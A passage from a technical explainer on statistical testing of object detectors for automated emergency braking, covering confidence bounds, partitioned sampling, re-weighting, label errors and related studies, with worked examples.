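An upper confidence bound avoids this problem. For one partition with k failures in n independent encounters, the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the failure probability at which a result as good as this one, k failures or fewer, would have only a 5% chance:

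sum for j from 0 to k of C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j encounters out of n. With no failures only one term remains, (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and the solution is very close to 3/n. So 3,000 encounters without a failure support the claim that the failure probability is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. A single failure raises the 3 to 4.7, and a second raises it to 6.3. The formula needs independent trials, so twenty pictures of the same truck do not count as twenty encounters.

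Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, apply the exact bound to a component that recognises stop signs on public streets in Germany. They want 99.99% confidence that the probability of the component missing a sign is at most 0.002. With 100,000 test images, each containing a stop sign, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149. This limit is below the 200 misses expected on average from a component exactly at the target because the required confidence is so high.

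Kläs and his co-authors then drop the assumption that the car is used only in the conditions it was designed for. It may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Nobody can test such cases representatively, so they assume that the component fails in all of them. If such cases make up 0.05% of use, the component's failure rate on German signs can be at most about 0.0015 instead of 0.002, which by the same calculation allows only about 105 misses.

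In the weighted sum, this is a partition with weight 0.0005 and failure probability 1. A team can also assign a failure probability of 1 to any partition inside the ODD that it could not test, such as a bus standing sideways in fog. But if the overall target is one failure in 100,000 encounters, the untested partitions together can't make up more than one encounter in 100,000, even with a perfect detector everywhere else.

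### Three partitions without a failure

Suppose a new version of the detector completes the 30,000 dry, 3,000 rainy and 300 foggy encounters without failing. The obvious approach is to compute a bound for each partition and take the weighted sum. To have 95% confidence in all three bounds at once, the tester allows each a third of the 5% error, which raises the constant from 3.0 to 4.1.

| Condition | Weight | Encounters | Bound in the partition | Weight × bound |
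|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.90 | 30,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rain | 0.08 | 3,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fog | 0.02 | 300 | 1.4 × 10⁻² | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |

The total is 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, or five failures in 10,000 encounters, and over half of it comes from the 2% of encounters in fog.

The team can lower this bound without any extra tests. It is 4.1 times the sum of wᵢ/nᵢ, which is smallest when each nᵢ is proportional to the square root of wᵢ. That means 23,010 encounters in dry weather, 6,860 in rain and 3,430 in fog. If the detector again doesn't fail, the bound is 2.3 × 10⁻⁴, less than half the earlier one.

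But a team that ignored the weather and sampled 33,300 encounters at random from real operation could claim 3.0/33,300, or 9.0 × 10⁻⁵, which is better than either.

Adding the separate bounds combines three worst cases that cannot plausibly occur together. The 300 foggy encounters do not rule out a failure probability of 1.4% in fog, and the 30,000 dry ones do not rule out 0.014% in dry weather. But a detector that was as bad as its bound in all three conditions would get through the whole test without a failure only once in 216,000 attempts. The random sample only has to rule out a high average failure rate.

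A tighter joint bound removes most of the waste. Instead of bounding each partition, the tester considers every combination of failure probabilities that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time, and takes the one with the highest weighted sum. For small probabilities the chance of a clean result is about e^−(n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …), so the sum in the exponent can be at most 3.0. The worst combination puts all of it into the partition with the largest ratio of weight to tests, which gives

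bound = 3.0 × largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ.

Statisticians know this as a Buehler bound. For the three ways of dividing up the 33,300 encounters, the results are:

| Allocation (dry / rain / fog) | Separate bounds, added up | Joint bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 / 3,000 / 300 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 23,010 / 6,860 / 3,430 (square root of weight) | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 29,970 / 2,664 / 666 (proportional to weight) | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

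If the tester allocates tests in proportion to the weights and uses the joint bound, the partitioned test is exactly as good as the random sample. Once there are failures, the joint bound takes more work, because the tester has to decide in advance which results count as better than others and a computer has to search the combinations.

### Partition testing against random testing

Software engineers argued for a decade about whether partitioning the inputs is worth the effort, though they judged it by a slightly different measure, the chance that a test set finds at least one failure. In *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, Duran and Ntafos (1984) ran simulations and found that random testing did nearly as well as partition testing. This challenged the textbook view, since random testing takes far less analysis. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) repeated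 the comparison under other assumptions and reached much the same result.

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing Partition Testing Strategies*, showed mathematically that partition testing can be better than, worse than or equal to random testing, depending on where the failures are. A small example with 100 tests and the same three weights illustrates this. In both columns, the detector fails in 1% of all encounters.

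| Tests (dry / rain / fog) | All failures in fog | All failures in dry weather |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 63% | 63% |
| 90 / 8 / 2 | 75% | 63% |
| 34 / 33 / 33 | almost 100% | 32% |

Running the same number of tests in each condition works very well if the failures are in fog, but badly if they are in dry weather, because two-thirds of the tests then go to conditions without failures. Allocating tests in proportion to how often each condition occurs is never worse than random testing. *On the Relationship Between Partition and Random Testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) proved this in general and settled most of the argument. The same inequality explains the joint bound, because a proportional test is never more likely to show no failures than a random sample of the same size, so a result with no failures is at least as strong as evidence.

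A team that knows where its detector is weak therefore gains by testing more there, and a team that doesn't know should stay close to the operational proportions. Detector teams usually know only some of the weak spots. They can be fairly sure that fog is harder than sunshine, but have little idea whether tankers are harder than box trucks.

### What the partitions buy

The random sample's 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ is an average for one mix of weather. It is compatible with a failure probability of 0.45% in fog, because such a sample contains only about 666 foggy encounters. With the square-root allocation, the upper bound for fog is 0.09%, which matters when deciding whether to allow the system to be used in fog.

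The average also becomes outdated when the mix of conditions changes. Suppose the car moves to a region where 10% of encounters are in fog and 82% in dry weather. The joint bound from the random sample rises to 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the old figure, and a team that did not record the weather cannot compute a new one. The joint bound from the square-root allocation is almost unchanged at 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

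O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) made this kind of re-weighting their main proposal in *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*. Their motivating example is a perception network that developers test in Palo Alto and then use in Seattle. The new weights come from weather records, so the developers don't need to label new data. The researchers tried the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a moving obstacle. They divided the three variables that define each situation (the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the goal's position) into ten ranges each, which makes 1,000 partitions. Of 100,000 simulated runs, 90.35% succeeded, 4.18% failed harmlessly and 5.47% ended in a collision. They then re-weighted these results for four new mixes of conditions, some much safer or more dangerous than the test, and report accurate predictions.

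However, the robot is an easier case than a camera because three numbers describe each of its situations completely, while a camera partition such as "truck, from behind, in rain" covers many different images. O'Brien et al. leave the extension to cameras for future work. Re-weighting also depends on the uniformity requirement, since it assumes that rain in Seattle is as hard for the detector as rain in Palo Alto.

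Partitioning also makes rare conditions easier to test. If 2% of encounters with stopped vehicles happen in fog, a car has to meet about 171,500 stopped vehicles to meet 3,430 in fog. With a separate fog partition, the team can send its cars to foggy valleys in November and then weight the results by fog's 2% share of encounters.

### The cost of many partitions

Three partitions are manageable, but the illustrative grid in the previous section had 1,440. To claim a failure probability below 10⁻³ in each of them, at 95% confidence, a team needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure per partition, or 4.3 million altogether. For 10⁻⁵ it needs 431 million. If all the claims are to hold at the same time with 95% confidence, each partition needs about 3.4 times as many encounters, which brings the total for 10⁻³ to almost 15 million.

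If each test car meets two stopped vehicles an hour, a thousand cars driving eight hours a day would collect 4.3 million encounters in about nine months and 431 million in 74 years. Even these estimates assume all the partitions are equally common. Simulated encounters could fill the rare partitions if the detector fails as often in simulation as on the road.

The same 4.3 million encounters, taken at random from real operation, would support an overall rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷. Requiring the same low rate in every partition therefore takes a great many tests, and the weighted sum does not require it. A partition that contains one encounter in 10,000 adds only 10⁻⁷ to the total if its failure probability is 10⁻³. Most of the work on neural networks is about how to place tests where they most affect the combined estimate.

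### Very small cells

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) at the University of Liverpool instead divide the input space into partitions, or cells, so small that every input in a cell has the same true label. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, they estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next input wrong. Their main example is a puzzle set by Siemens Mobility, in which the classifier has to tell apart two kinds of point in a square.

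1. Find the smallest distance between two points with different labels, here 0.004013, and cut the square into cells with sides slightly shorter than that. This gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. Estimate the weight of each cell by replacing every recorded point with a small smooth hump and adding up the humps. The points need no labels for this.
3. Draw random points inside each cell and count how many the network misclassifies. The label of any recorded point in the cell serves as the right answer.
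4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its weight and add up the results.

The weights are also estimates, so the variance has extra terms. Each cell contributes E[λ]²V[w] + E[w]²V[λ] + V[λ]V[w], where λ is the cell's failure probability, w its weight, E the estimate and V its variance. This refinement is useful for road vehicles too. If the fog weight in the earlier example were 2%, give or take half a percentage point, that alone would add an uncertainty of 0.5 in 10,000 to the overall figure, not much less than the sampling error with the best allocation. The formula assumes that the weights are independent, which they can't be because they add up to 1, and Zhao and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify.

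For the points in the square, the method gives an error probability of 0.4891%, with an upper bound of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. But with the variance printed in the paper, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.88%, so either that variance is really a standard deviation or the reported bound is too low.

A bigger worry is that the same network misclassified 1.8% of the ordinary test points, nearly four times the estimate. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its prediction. But the estimate could also be low because the method misses errors. Many cells contain no recorded point, and for those the method treats the network's majority prediction as correct, so it records no error if the network is wrong throughout the cell.

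Pictures cause a different problem because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For two standard collections of small pictures, the group therefore used another network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, then tested only the cells with the largest weights. On the harder collection, the estimated failure rate was 23.4%, compared with an ordinary test error of 8.5%. The estimate was thus far above the measured error here, but far below it in the other case. The extra failures here come from artificial pixel noise around each picture, and whether they belong in a failure rate depends on how often a real camera produces such noise.

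Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, took a weighted average over randomly selected cells instead of using the heaviest ones. They applied this to YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, in a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage, and to a real wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. They removed pictures with several objects from the underwater data because these were too complicated for the method. They therefore measured how often the network names an object wrongly, not how often it overlooks one.

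Training a network on deliberately disturbed images usually makes it more robust, but it lowered the average precision of the robot's detector, a standard accuracy score, from 0.98 to 0.81. Dong and colleagues conclude that such training can reduce reliability overall. The approach has fairly clear limits for trucks on a road, because testing a thousand noisy copies of one photograph shows a lot about how the detector handles noise but very little about how it will handle the next truck.

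### Test effort according to risk

Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich use larger partitions that people can name. In *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022), they call their fine-grained division of the ODD a μODD, or micro-ODD. They break down the acceptable risk of the whole system into numerical targets for each neural network in the perception chain. Because they consider complete test coverage infeasible, they distribute the tests over the areas of the μODD according to the risk in each.

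If each partition also has a severity sᵢ, the quantity to keep small is the sum of wᵢsᵢpᵢ, and the square-root rule assigns tests in proportion to √(wᵢsᵢ). If a missed truck is ten times as harmful on a motorway as on a slow street, the motorway partition should get about three times as many tests as an equally common slow-street partition.

The strategy also relates the required coverage and confidence to the safety integrity levels in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, which grades safety functions from 1 to 4. For a function in frequent use, level 1 means fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each further level is ten times stricter. If the braking car meets two stopped vehicles an hour, level 1 corresponds to fewer than 5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per encounter. Showing this would require about 600,000 encounters from real operation without a dangerous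 failure, and level 3 would require about 60 million. These large numbers are one reason to divide the target among several sensors before testing the camera.

### Updating the estimate on the road

Four years later, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), from the same institute, published a method in *CUBICS* that keeps collecting evidence after the detector is in use. It is intended for a detector in shadow mode, which processes real camera images while something else controls the car. They call the partitions situations, such as "fog, at dawn or dusk", and keep a separate running count of successes and failures for each.

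A Bayesian method estimates the success rate in each situation from the counts of successes and failures, starting with no prior knowledge. After r successes and s failures, the expected success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), and a separate uncertainty value, 2/(r + s + 2), shrinks as evidence accumulates. If the car's sensors are only 80% sure that it is raining, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather. The overall rate is a weighted sum of the estimates for all situations.

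Herd and his co-authors tried the method on YOLOv12, a recent detector, using 10,000 labelled driving images from the public BDD100K dataset. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 labelled people, or 65.3%. It found 65.0% in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

The sample of 22 people is small, but if they were independent cases, a detector with a true rate of 65% would do this badly only about six times in 100,000. But they may well come from a handful of pictures, which would make the result much less certain. The low share for people in general is less alarming than it seems, because the count includes distant and half-hidden pedestrians whom no car would have to brake for.

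The weighted sum gives the same overall figure, 65.3%, but its uncertainty value is 21 times as large. Herd and colleagues go too far in taking this as evidence that the simple average is overconfident. Their weights come from the same pictures as the results, so the weighted sum is just the number of people found divided by the number of people present, and it has the same sampling error as the simple average. The wider range is a sensible precaution against a change in the weather mix, but it does not mean that the average for this mix is less well known.

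The starting assumption of ignorance distorts the combined rate more when failures are rare. Suppose a team has 10,000 encounters without a failure, spread evenly over the 1,440 partitions, or about seven in each. The update rule gives every partition an expected failure probability of 1/9, so the weighted sum is 11%. Pooled into one group, the same encounters give 0.01%. The published method has no remedy for this yet. Herd and his co-authors say that a realistic ODD would leave many situations with little data and a result that mostly reflects the starting assumption, and they suggest sharing evidence between related situations. Another way to make the starting assumption defensible is conservative Bayesian inference, which looks for the least favourable assumption consistent with a modest prior claim.

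CUBICS has two further gaps. It keeps counting old evidence even if the detector's behaviour changes over time, and its overall figure does not account for situations that nobody defined.

### Choosing which recordings to label

Labelling limits many projects, because test cars record far more images than people can annotate. The team therefore has to choose a few hundred or a few thousand to label. If the network is good, it will have got almost all the images in a random sample right.

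Suppose a team has 10,000 recorded pictures and can label only 400. The network had low confidence on 500 of them and was wrong on 50 of those. It was confident on the other 9,500 and wrong on 10 of them. The true failure rate is 0.6%. A random 400 would typically contain two or three failures. If the team takes 200 pictures from each group instead, it will find about 20. It counts each failure from the first group as 2.5 failures and each from the second as 47.5, because each labelled picture stands for that many recorded ones. The estimate is still right on average, and its typical error falls from about 0.39 to 0.24 percentage points.

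Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, developed a more adaptive version called DeepEST, which chooses pictures one at a time. With a probability of 0.8, it picks the next picture from those that look suspicious given the pictures already chosen. Otherwise it picks at random, so that the search does not stay in one part of the dataset. A picture can look suspicious because the network's confidence is low or because the picture is far from the training data, as measured inside the network. The estimator then corrects for the unequal chances of selection. In experiments with four networks and three datasets, the estimates were about as precise as those of earlier sampling methods, and DeepEST found 5 to 30 times as many errors with the same number of labels.

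Their later paper, *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), compares eight sampling techniques, five of them new. Some use confidence or distance to sort images into partitions, and others use them to set each image's chance of selection. The new techniques did better than the existing ones in almost all settings. The comparison covered classification and regression, but not object detection.

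All these techniques depend on how well the warning signal predicts failure. In the example, a single confident mistake among the 200 labelled pictures from the second group would add almost half a percentage point to the estimate, so the estimate would vary a lot between samples if the network were often confidently wrong. Object detectors add another difficulty. A detector that misses a truck completely produces no box or confidence score for it, so a search based on confidence cannot find the miss. A better signal would be a laser scanner registering something large where the camera network detects nothing on the road.

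## What tests on recorded driving data show

For the car with automatic emergency braking, a test on recorded data takes five steps.

1. Test cars drive on ordinary roads and store what their sensors register, along with the time, speed and position.
2. Annotators mark every vehicle. Software usually proposes the boxes and people correct them. Because the software works after the drive, it can go backwards in time, so a truck that is easy to recognise at 30 metres also gets a box in the earlier images.
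3. A person or a program tags each approach to a stopped vehicle with its partition, such as "truck, from behind, straight road, rain by day".
4. Engineers replay the stored images through the detector and compare its reports with the labels, for example to see whether it reported the truck before the car was within 80 metres.
5. They count the encounters and failures in each partition and combine them with the exposure weights.

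Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) point out in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* that a recording fixes only the sensors and where they are mounted, so engineers can run any number of detector versions on the same drives. Each reuse weakens the test a little, because developers keep the versions that did well on those particular drives. The recorded car also cannot react to a new version's output, so if that version would have made the car brake earlier, the recording still shows the approach at the old speed.

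The YOLOv12 figures from CUBICS come from a test on recorded driving data, although Herd and colleagues counted people in images rather than encounters with people. The figures describe the recorded conditions, but a team usually wants to rely on them in other conditions.

### Moving a setting from clear weather into rain

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tests whether a detector setting chosen to make false reports of cars rare on dry roads still works in other conditions. The detector uses laser scans and consists of four PointPillars networks, a 2019 design, which differ only in the random numbers used to start their training. It reports a car if at least three networks place one in roughly the same spot.

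The outputs of the four networks also provide two indicators of uncertainty. The spatial indicator is 1 minus the average intersection over union between the networks' boxes, so it rises as the boxes overlap less. The existence indicator is 1 minus the networks' average confidence. The system discards every detection whose indicator is above a threshold. A lower threshold removes more detections of phantom cars but also more detections of real ones.

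Patel and Jung's performance target limits the share of wrong detections among those that the system accepts, computed for each frame (one laser scan) and averaged over frames. They set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, and added 5% and 10% to explore how the test behaves. The test works as follows:

1. Put 45% of the frames aside for choosing a threshold and another 45% for testing it. The remaining 10% fix the list of candidate thresholds.
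2. In one condition, such as clear weather, go through the candidates from the strictest upwards. Keep the last one that meets the limit, with an error probability of 5%, before the first one that fails.
3. Apply this threshold unchanged to the test frames of another condition, such as rain, and compute a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there.
4. If the whole interval lies at or below the limit, the target is "applicable" in rain. If the whole interval lies above it, the target is "not applicable". If the limit falls inside the interval, the outcome is "not determined".

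They moved thresholds in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. Changing the dataset served as a control because it changes the sensor, the location, the traffic and the networks at once. They repeated everything with five random splits of the frames.

Counted in frames, 168 of the 240 outcomes were either applicable or not applicable. At the 1% limit, one transfer, moving the spatial indicator's threshold from nuScenes to KITTI, failed in all five divisions. Two transfers between distances also failed, one in a single division and the other in three. Rain caused no failures at 1%. At 10%, thresholds moved into rain missed the target in at least four divisions for at least one indicator, as did thresholds moved to far cars. Thresholds moved in the opposite directions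 always met the target.

#### Why the setting stopped working

Wrong detections made up 34% of all reported cars in the near part of KITTI and 76% in the far part. If a threshold accepted 90% of the correct detections and 10% of the wrong ones in both parts, 5% of the accepted detections would be wrong in the near part and 26% in the far part, even though the indicator separated correct from wrong detections equally well in both. In the tests, the indicator also separated them somewhat less well at a distance.

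Developers often judge an uncertainty indicator by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC measures only how well the indicator separates correct detections from wrong ones, so it can stay high even when more detections are wrong. In rain the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, while the share of wrong detections increased from 33% to 42% and the target was not met at the 10% limit.

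The scale of the spatial indicator differed between the datasets, with a typical correct detection at 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI. A threshold taken from nuScenes was therefore too lenient on KITTI, where it accepted about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%.

A threshold can pass after a transfer by rejecting nearly every detection, because a frame in which the system accepts nothing counts as having no wrong detections. If the system accepts a detection in fewer than 1% of frames, it meets the 1% limit even if every accepted detection is a phantom. At that limit, the thresholds that passed after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections. When a braking system rejects a correct detection of a truck, it misses the truck. Patel and Jung recommend a second target for missed objects.

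### Frames from the same drive

In these results, every frame counts as a separate piece of evidence. But nuScenes scenes last about 20 seconds and have a labelled frame every half second, so a parked van can appear in 40 frames. If the detector misses it in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, distinguish influences on a sensor by how long they last. A low sun, a gust of rain or a poorly reflecting object affects a sensor for a few seconds and causes several errors in a row, and these can be counted as one event. Weather lasts for hours and changes the error rate, so the test has to contain each kind of weather in the right proportion.

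Survey statisticians have a formula for the loss of information. If each scene has m frames and the correlation between the results of two frames in a scene is ρ, then n frames are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The validation part of nuScenes has 6,019 labelled frames from 150 scenes. With a correlation of 0.1 they are worth about 1,230 independent frames, with 0.5 about 290, and with 1 only 150. Patel and Jung have not yet estimated the correlation in their data.

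Randomly dividing the frames also puts one frame of the van in the data used to choose the threshold and the next in the data used to test it, so the threshold is tested partly on images nearly identical to those used to choose it. ISO/PAS 8800 lists nearly identical frames in the training and test data as a lack of independence.

Patel and Jung therefore repeated the analysis with whole recorded sequences as the unit, a sequence being one nuScenes scene or one KITTI drive. Decided outcomes fell from 168 to 5, all of them "applicable" at the exploratory limit of 10%. They also ran the analysis with each sequence kept in one part but frames still counted, and the transfers that had consistently failed before failed again. So mixing neighbouring frames does not explain the failures, although their stated error probability remains unreliable.

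Counting each sequence as one observation is conservative because it ignores variation within the sequence. It may still overstate the number of independent observations, since several nuScenes scenes can come from one continuous drive.

### How many recordings a claim needs

A team can work out the smallest useful number of recordings before anyone drives. The upper confidence bound for a test without failures (the zero-failure bound), solved for the number of independent units n, gives

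n ≥ ln δ′ / ln(1 − α),

where α is the limit on wrong detections and δ′ the permitted error probability. Patel and Jung allow an error probability of 5% for choosing a threshold and 2.5% for testing it, and the two steps need separate data:

| Limit on wrong detections | Units to choose a threshold | Units to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 |

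These numbers apply to each condition separately, and any unit with an error raises them. KITTI's 45 validation drives give about 20 for each step, too few for any limit in the table. The 150 nuScenes scenes give 68 and 67, enough only for the 10% limit. Rain has only 9 to 12 scenes in each part, too few even for that limit. Counted in frames, both datasets have enough for 1% in every condition, and neither has enough for 0.1%.

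At 1%, a team needs 667 rainy sequences for the two steps together. Daytime rain made up 24 of the 150 nuScenes scenes, so at that proportion the team would have to record about 4,170 scenes, or 23 hours. That is a modest amount of recording, but it is enough only if every 20-second scene counts as independent. If all the scenes recorded in one shower count as one unit, the team needs 667 showers.

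### Looking for failures in the riskiest frames

Rain is fairly common in these recordings, but some conditions hardly appear at all. A team with little time for inspection may also prefer to inspect the conditions where it expects problems. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026), by Hüger of the automotive software company CARIAD, describes a procedure for this called Risk-Informed Slice Coverage.

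Hüger asked a language model for conditions that make pedestrians hard to detect, reviewed the list, and kept six that a program can recognise: night, pedestrians close to a vehicle (a stand-in for occlusion), small or distant pedestrians, motion blur, glare and crowds. Each has a weight based on severity, frequency, difficulty and the danger that people trust the detector too much. Closeness to a vehicle has the highest weight (0.23), followed by night (0.19), and motion blur has the lowest (0.05). A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of the conditions present in it.

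The experiment used 1,000 front-camera frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset and YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a common detector. Hüger compared the 200 frames with the highest scores to 200 random ones. A frame contained a "critical failure" if the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it and at least one of the six conditions applied. Critical failures occurred in 34.0% of the random frames, 98.5% of the highest-scoring frames, and 35.0% of the frames selected by a simple hand-written rule.

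Most of this difference follows from the definition of a critical failure, which requires a risk score above zero. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames had such a score, so about 73 of the 200 random frames could count as critical failures, and 68 did. The detector was so weak that it missed someone in nearly every frame with a risk condition, however the frame was chosen. In the random frames, it missed 95.5% of labelled pedestrians. Testing a stronger detector would better show whether the scores predict failure.

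The miss rate was lower in the selected frames, at 87.3%. The program identifies crowds, small pedestrians and closeness to vehicles from the detector's output, so it cannot give a frame any of these tags if the detector detects nobody in it. The program therefore puts some of the worst frames at the bottom of the list.

#### From an audit to a rate

Hüger warns that the figures measure the yield of an inspection and do not estimate how robust the detector is. For example, a hypothetical better detector might fail in 20 of the 200 riskiest frames and in 4 of the other 800. Its true failure rate would be 2.4%, but the rate in the 200 selected frames would be 10%. Multiplying 10% by the selected frames' share of the pool, one-fifth, gives 2%, which accounts for the failures in those frames but omits the 4 in the others.

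Reweighting cannot fill this gap, because it requires every picture to have some chance of selection, as in DeepEST, and the other 800 frames had none. If the team inspects 100 of the risky frames and 100 random frames from the other 800, it will find about 10 failures instead of 20, but it can estimate the failure rate in both groups. If the 100 ordinary frames contain no failures, the rate among the 800 could still be as high as 3%. The overall rate would then lie between 2% and 4.4%, before allowing for sampling error among the risky frames. Hüger also suggests adding random controls and quotas for each condition in future work.

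Selection also cannot produce conditions that nobody recorded. Only two frames in the pool (0.2%) were taken at night, and the procedure found both. Even if the detector had made no mistake in either, its failure probability at night could be as high as 78% at 95% confidence. Glare appeared in three frames, none of which were selected. Hüger's rule is to report the result anyway and state which conditions have too little evidence.

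### Staging the missing conditions on a track

A team that lacks night recordings can stage night scenes on a closed track, where it controls the light. Hsu (2023), in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, analysed tests of this kind that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration supervised in 2020. Eleven vehicles of model year 2020, from ten manufacturers, drove at 40 km/h towards a mannequin with swinging arms. The mannequin crossed from the near side at 5 km/h, crossed from the far side at 8 km/h, stood with its back to the car, or walked away from it. The drivers repeated the runs by day, at night with low beam and at night with high beam, without street lighting or bad weather.

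A run counted as a detection if the car's forward collision warning sounded. Adding up the published counts for all the vehicles gives:

| Light | Runs | Runs without a warning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| Night, low beam | 152 | 50 | 33% |
| Night, high beam | 191 | 32 | 17% |

The averages hide large differences. Vehicles 6 and 8 warned in 36 of 37 runs by day and in none of their 22 runs with low beam. In 19 attempts, Vehicle 4 never warned of a crossing pedestrian in any light, but by day it warned every time the mannequin stood or walked in its lane. Vehicles 1 and 9 warned in every run.

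Hsu compared crossing with non-crossing pedestrians using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a difference this large between two small groups arises by chance. By day, three vehicles behaved differently in the two cases. Vehicle 7, for example, warned in all 11 runs with a crossing pedestrian but in only 1 of the 5 others. Hsu describes the high-beam results as similar to those by day, although the share of runs without a warning was twice as high.

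These tests expose weaknesses well but are poor evidence that none exist. Vehicle 1 completed 21 daytime runs without a failure, which is still compatible with a failure probability of 13%. The runs all used the same mannequin on the same road, so they varied less than encounters with 21 different pedestrians would. A missing warning may also not mean a missed detection, since the fault may lie in the software that decides when to warn. The vehicles are now six years old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

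Hsu also reviewed eight public pedestrian datasets from 2010 to 2020. Three contained rain, three contained night scenes, and none was described as including snow or fog. No dataset recorded whether the headlights were on low or high beam, so a test on those recordings could not have put the two settings in separate partitions, even though the setting made a large difference on the track.

### Errors in labels and tags

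A test on recorded data measures how often the detector disagrees with the labels. Some of these disagreements come from annotation errors, and at low failure rates most of them can. For example, if the detector fails in 10 of 100,000 recorded approaches to stopped trucks, a rate of 10⁻⁴, and the annotators make a mistake in 0.1% of the approaches, there are 10 detector failures and 100 annotation errors.

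If the labeling mistakes are misplaced boxes, or boxes around things that are not trucks, the detector will disagree with the labels in those 100 approaches even though it is right. The test then counts 110 failures, a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻³, which is eleven times the true rate. Correcting this takes little work, because someone only has to recheck the 110 cases.

Trucks without a label are more dangerous because approaches to them are never counted. The trucks that annotators overlook are likely to be dark, distant or half hidden, and these are also hard for the detector to find. If annotators overlooked trucks at random, the missing labels would hardly matter. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled trucks in addition to the labelled ones, and the detector misses half of them. The true number of failures is then 60, but the test still counts only 10. The 50 unlabelled trucks that the detector found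 appear as false detections, which a reviewer can recognise as real trucks, but nothing in the data indicates the 50 that it missed.

At one threshold in Patel and Jung's tests, the system accepted 1,536 KITTI detections that counted as wrong. These lay inside the camera's view and away from any marked object. Some may be cars that the annotators did not mark, but nobody has checked how many.

#### Better references

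Hoss and colleagues distinguish ground truth, a perfect description of the world, from a reference, which only has to be better than the system under test. Labels drawn on the detector's own camera images are a weak reference for anything the camera could not see. If a parked van hides a stopped motorcycle, neither the annotator nor the network can mark it, so a miss rate meant to include hidden objects comes out too low.

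Their review describes several independent references. Satellite receivers with correction signals can locate a test truck to within a few centimetres, but the truck must carry one, and tunnels or tall buildings disturb the signal. A drone's camera can see over parked vans, but not through treetops or bridges. Automatic references also introduce errors, such as those from clocks that are slightly out of step. These errors may never matter in a small trial, but they regularly cause false failures over the distances needed for a safety claim.

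#### Wrong partition, right label

Patel and Jung classed a nuScenes scene as rainy if its text description contained the word "rain". This does not distinguish a downpour from a wet road, so a correctly labelled truck can still be in the wrong partition.

In the earlier example with three kinds of weather, fog accounts for 2% of encounters, and the detector fails in 1% of those. Dry weather accounts for 90% of encounters, and the detector fails in 0.01% of those. If a program tags 1 in 100 dry encounters as foggy, almost a third of the encounters tagged as foggy are really dry, and the measured failure rate in fog drops from 1% to 0.69%. If the fog weight comes from weather records, the overall estimate falls from 3.7 to 3.1 failures per 10,000 encounters. If the team derives the weight from the same faulty tags, the two errors cancel out in the total, but the measured failure rate in fog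 is still too low.

Tagging errors do the most harm in rare partitions, because even a small share of frames mistagged from a common condition can outnumber the genuine cases. With two night frames in a thousand, a few frames from dark tunnels mistagged as night would outnumber the real ones.

### Testing without labels

Labelling millions of kilometres of driving data is too expensive. Instead, Berk, Schubert and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich and Audi propose comparing sensors that cover the same stretch of road, in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* ("Validating the environment perception of highly and fully automated vehicles", 2018).

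In the simplest case, the sensors never report phantom objects and their errors are independent. Any object that the camera and the radar both report is then real, so the laser scanner's detection probability is the share of these moments at which it also reports the object. If the camera and the radar agree 10,000 times and the laser scanner also reports the object in 9,900 of those cases, it detects 99% of objects. The same method gives the detection probabilities of the camera and the radar.

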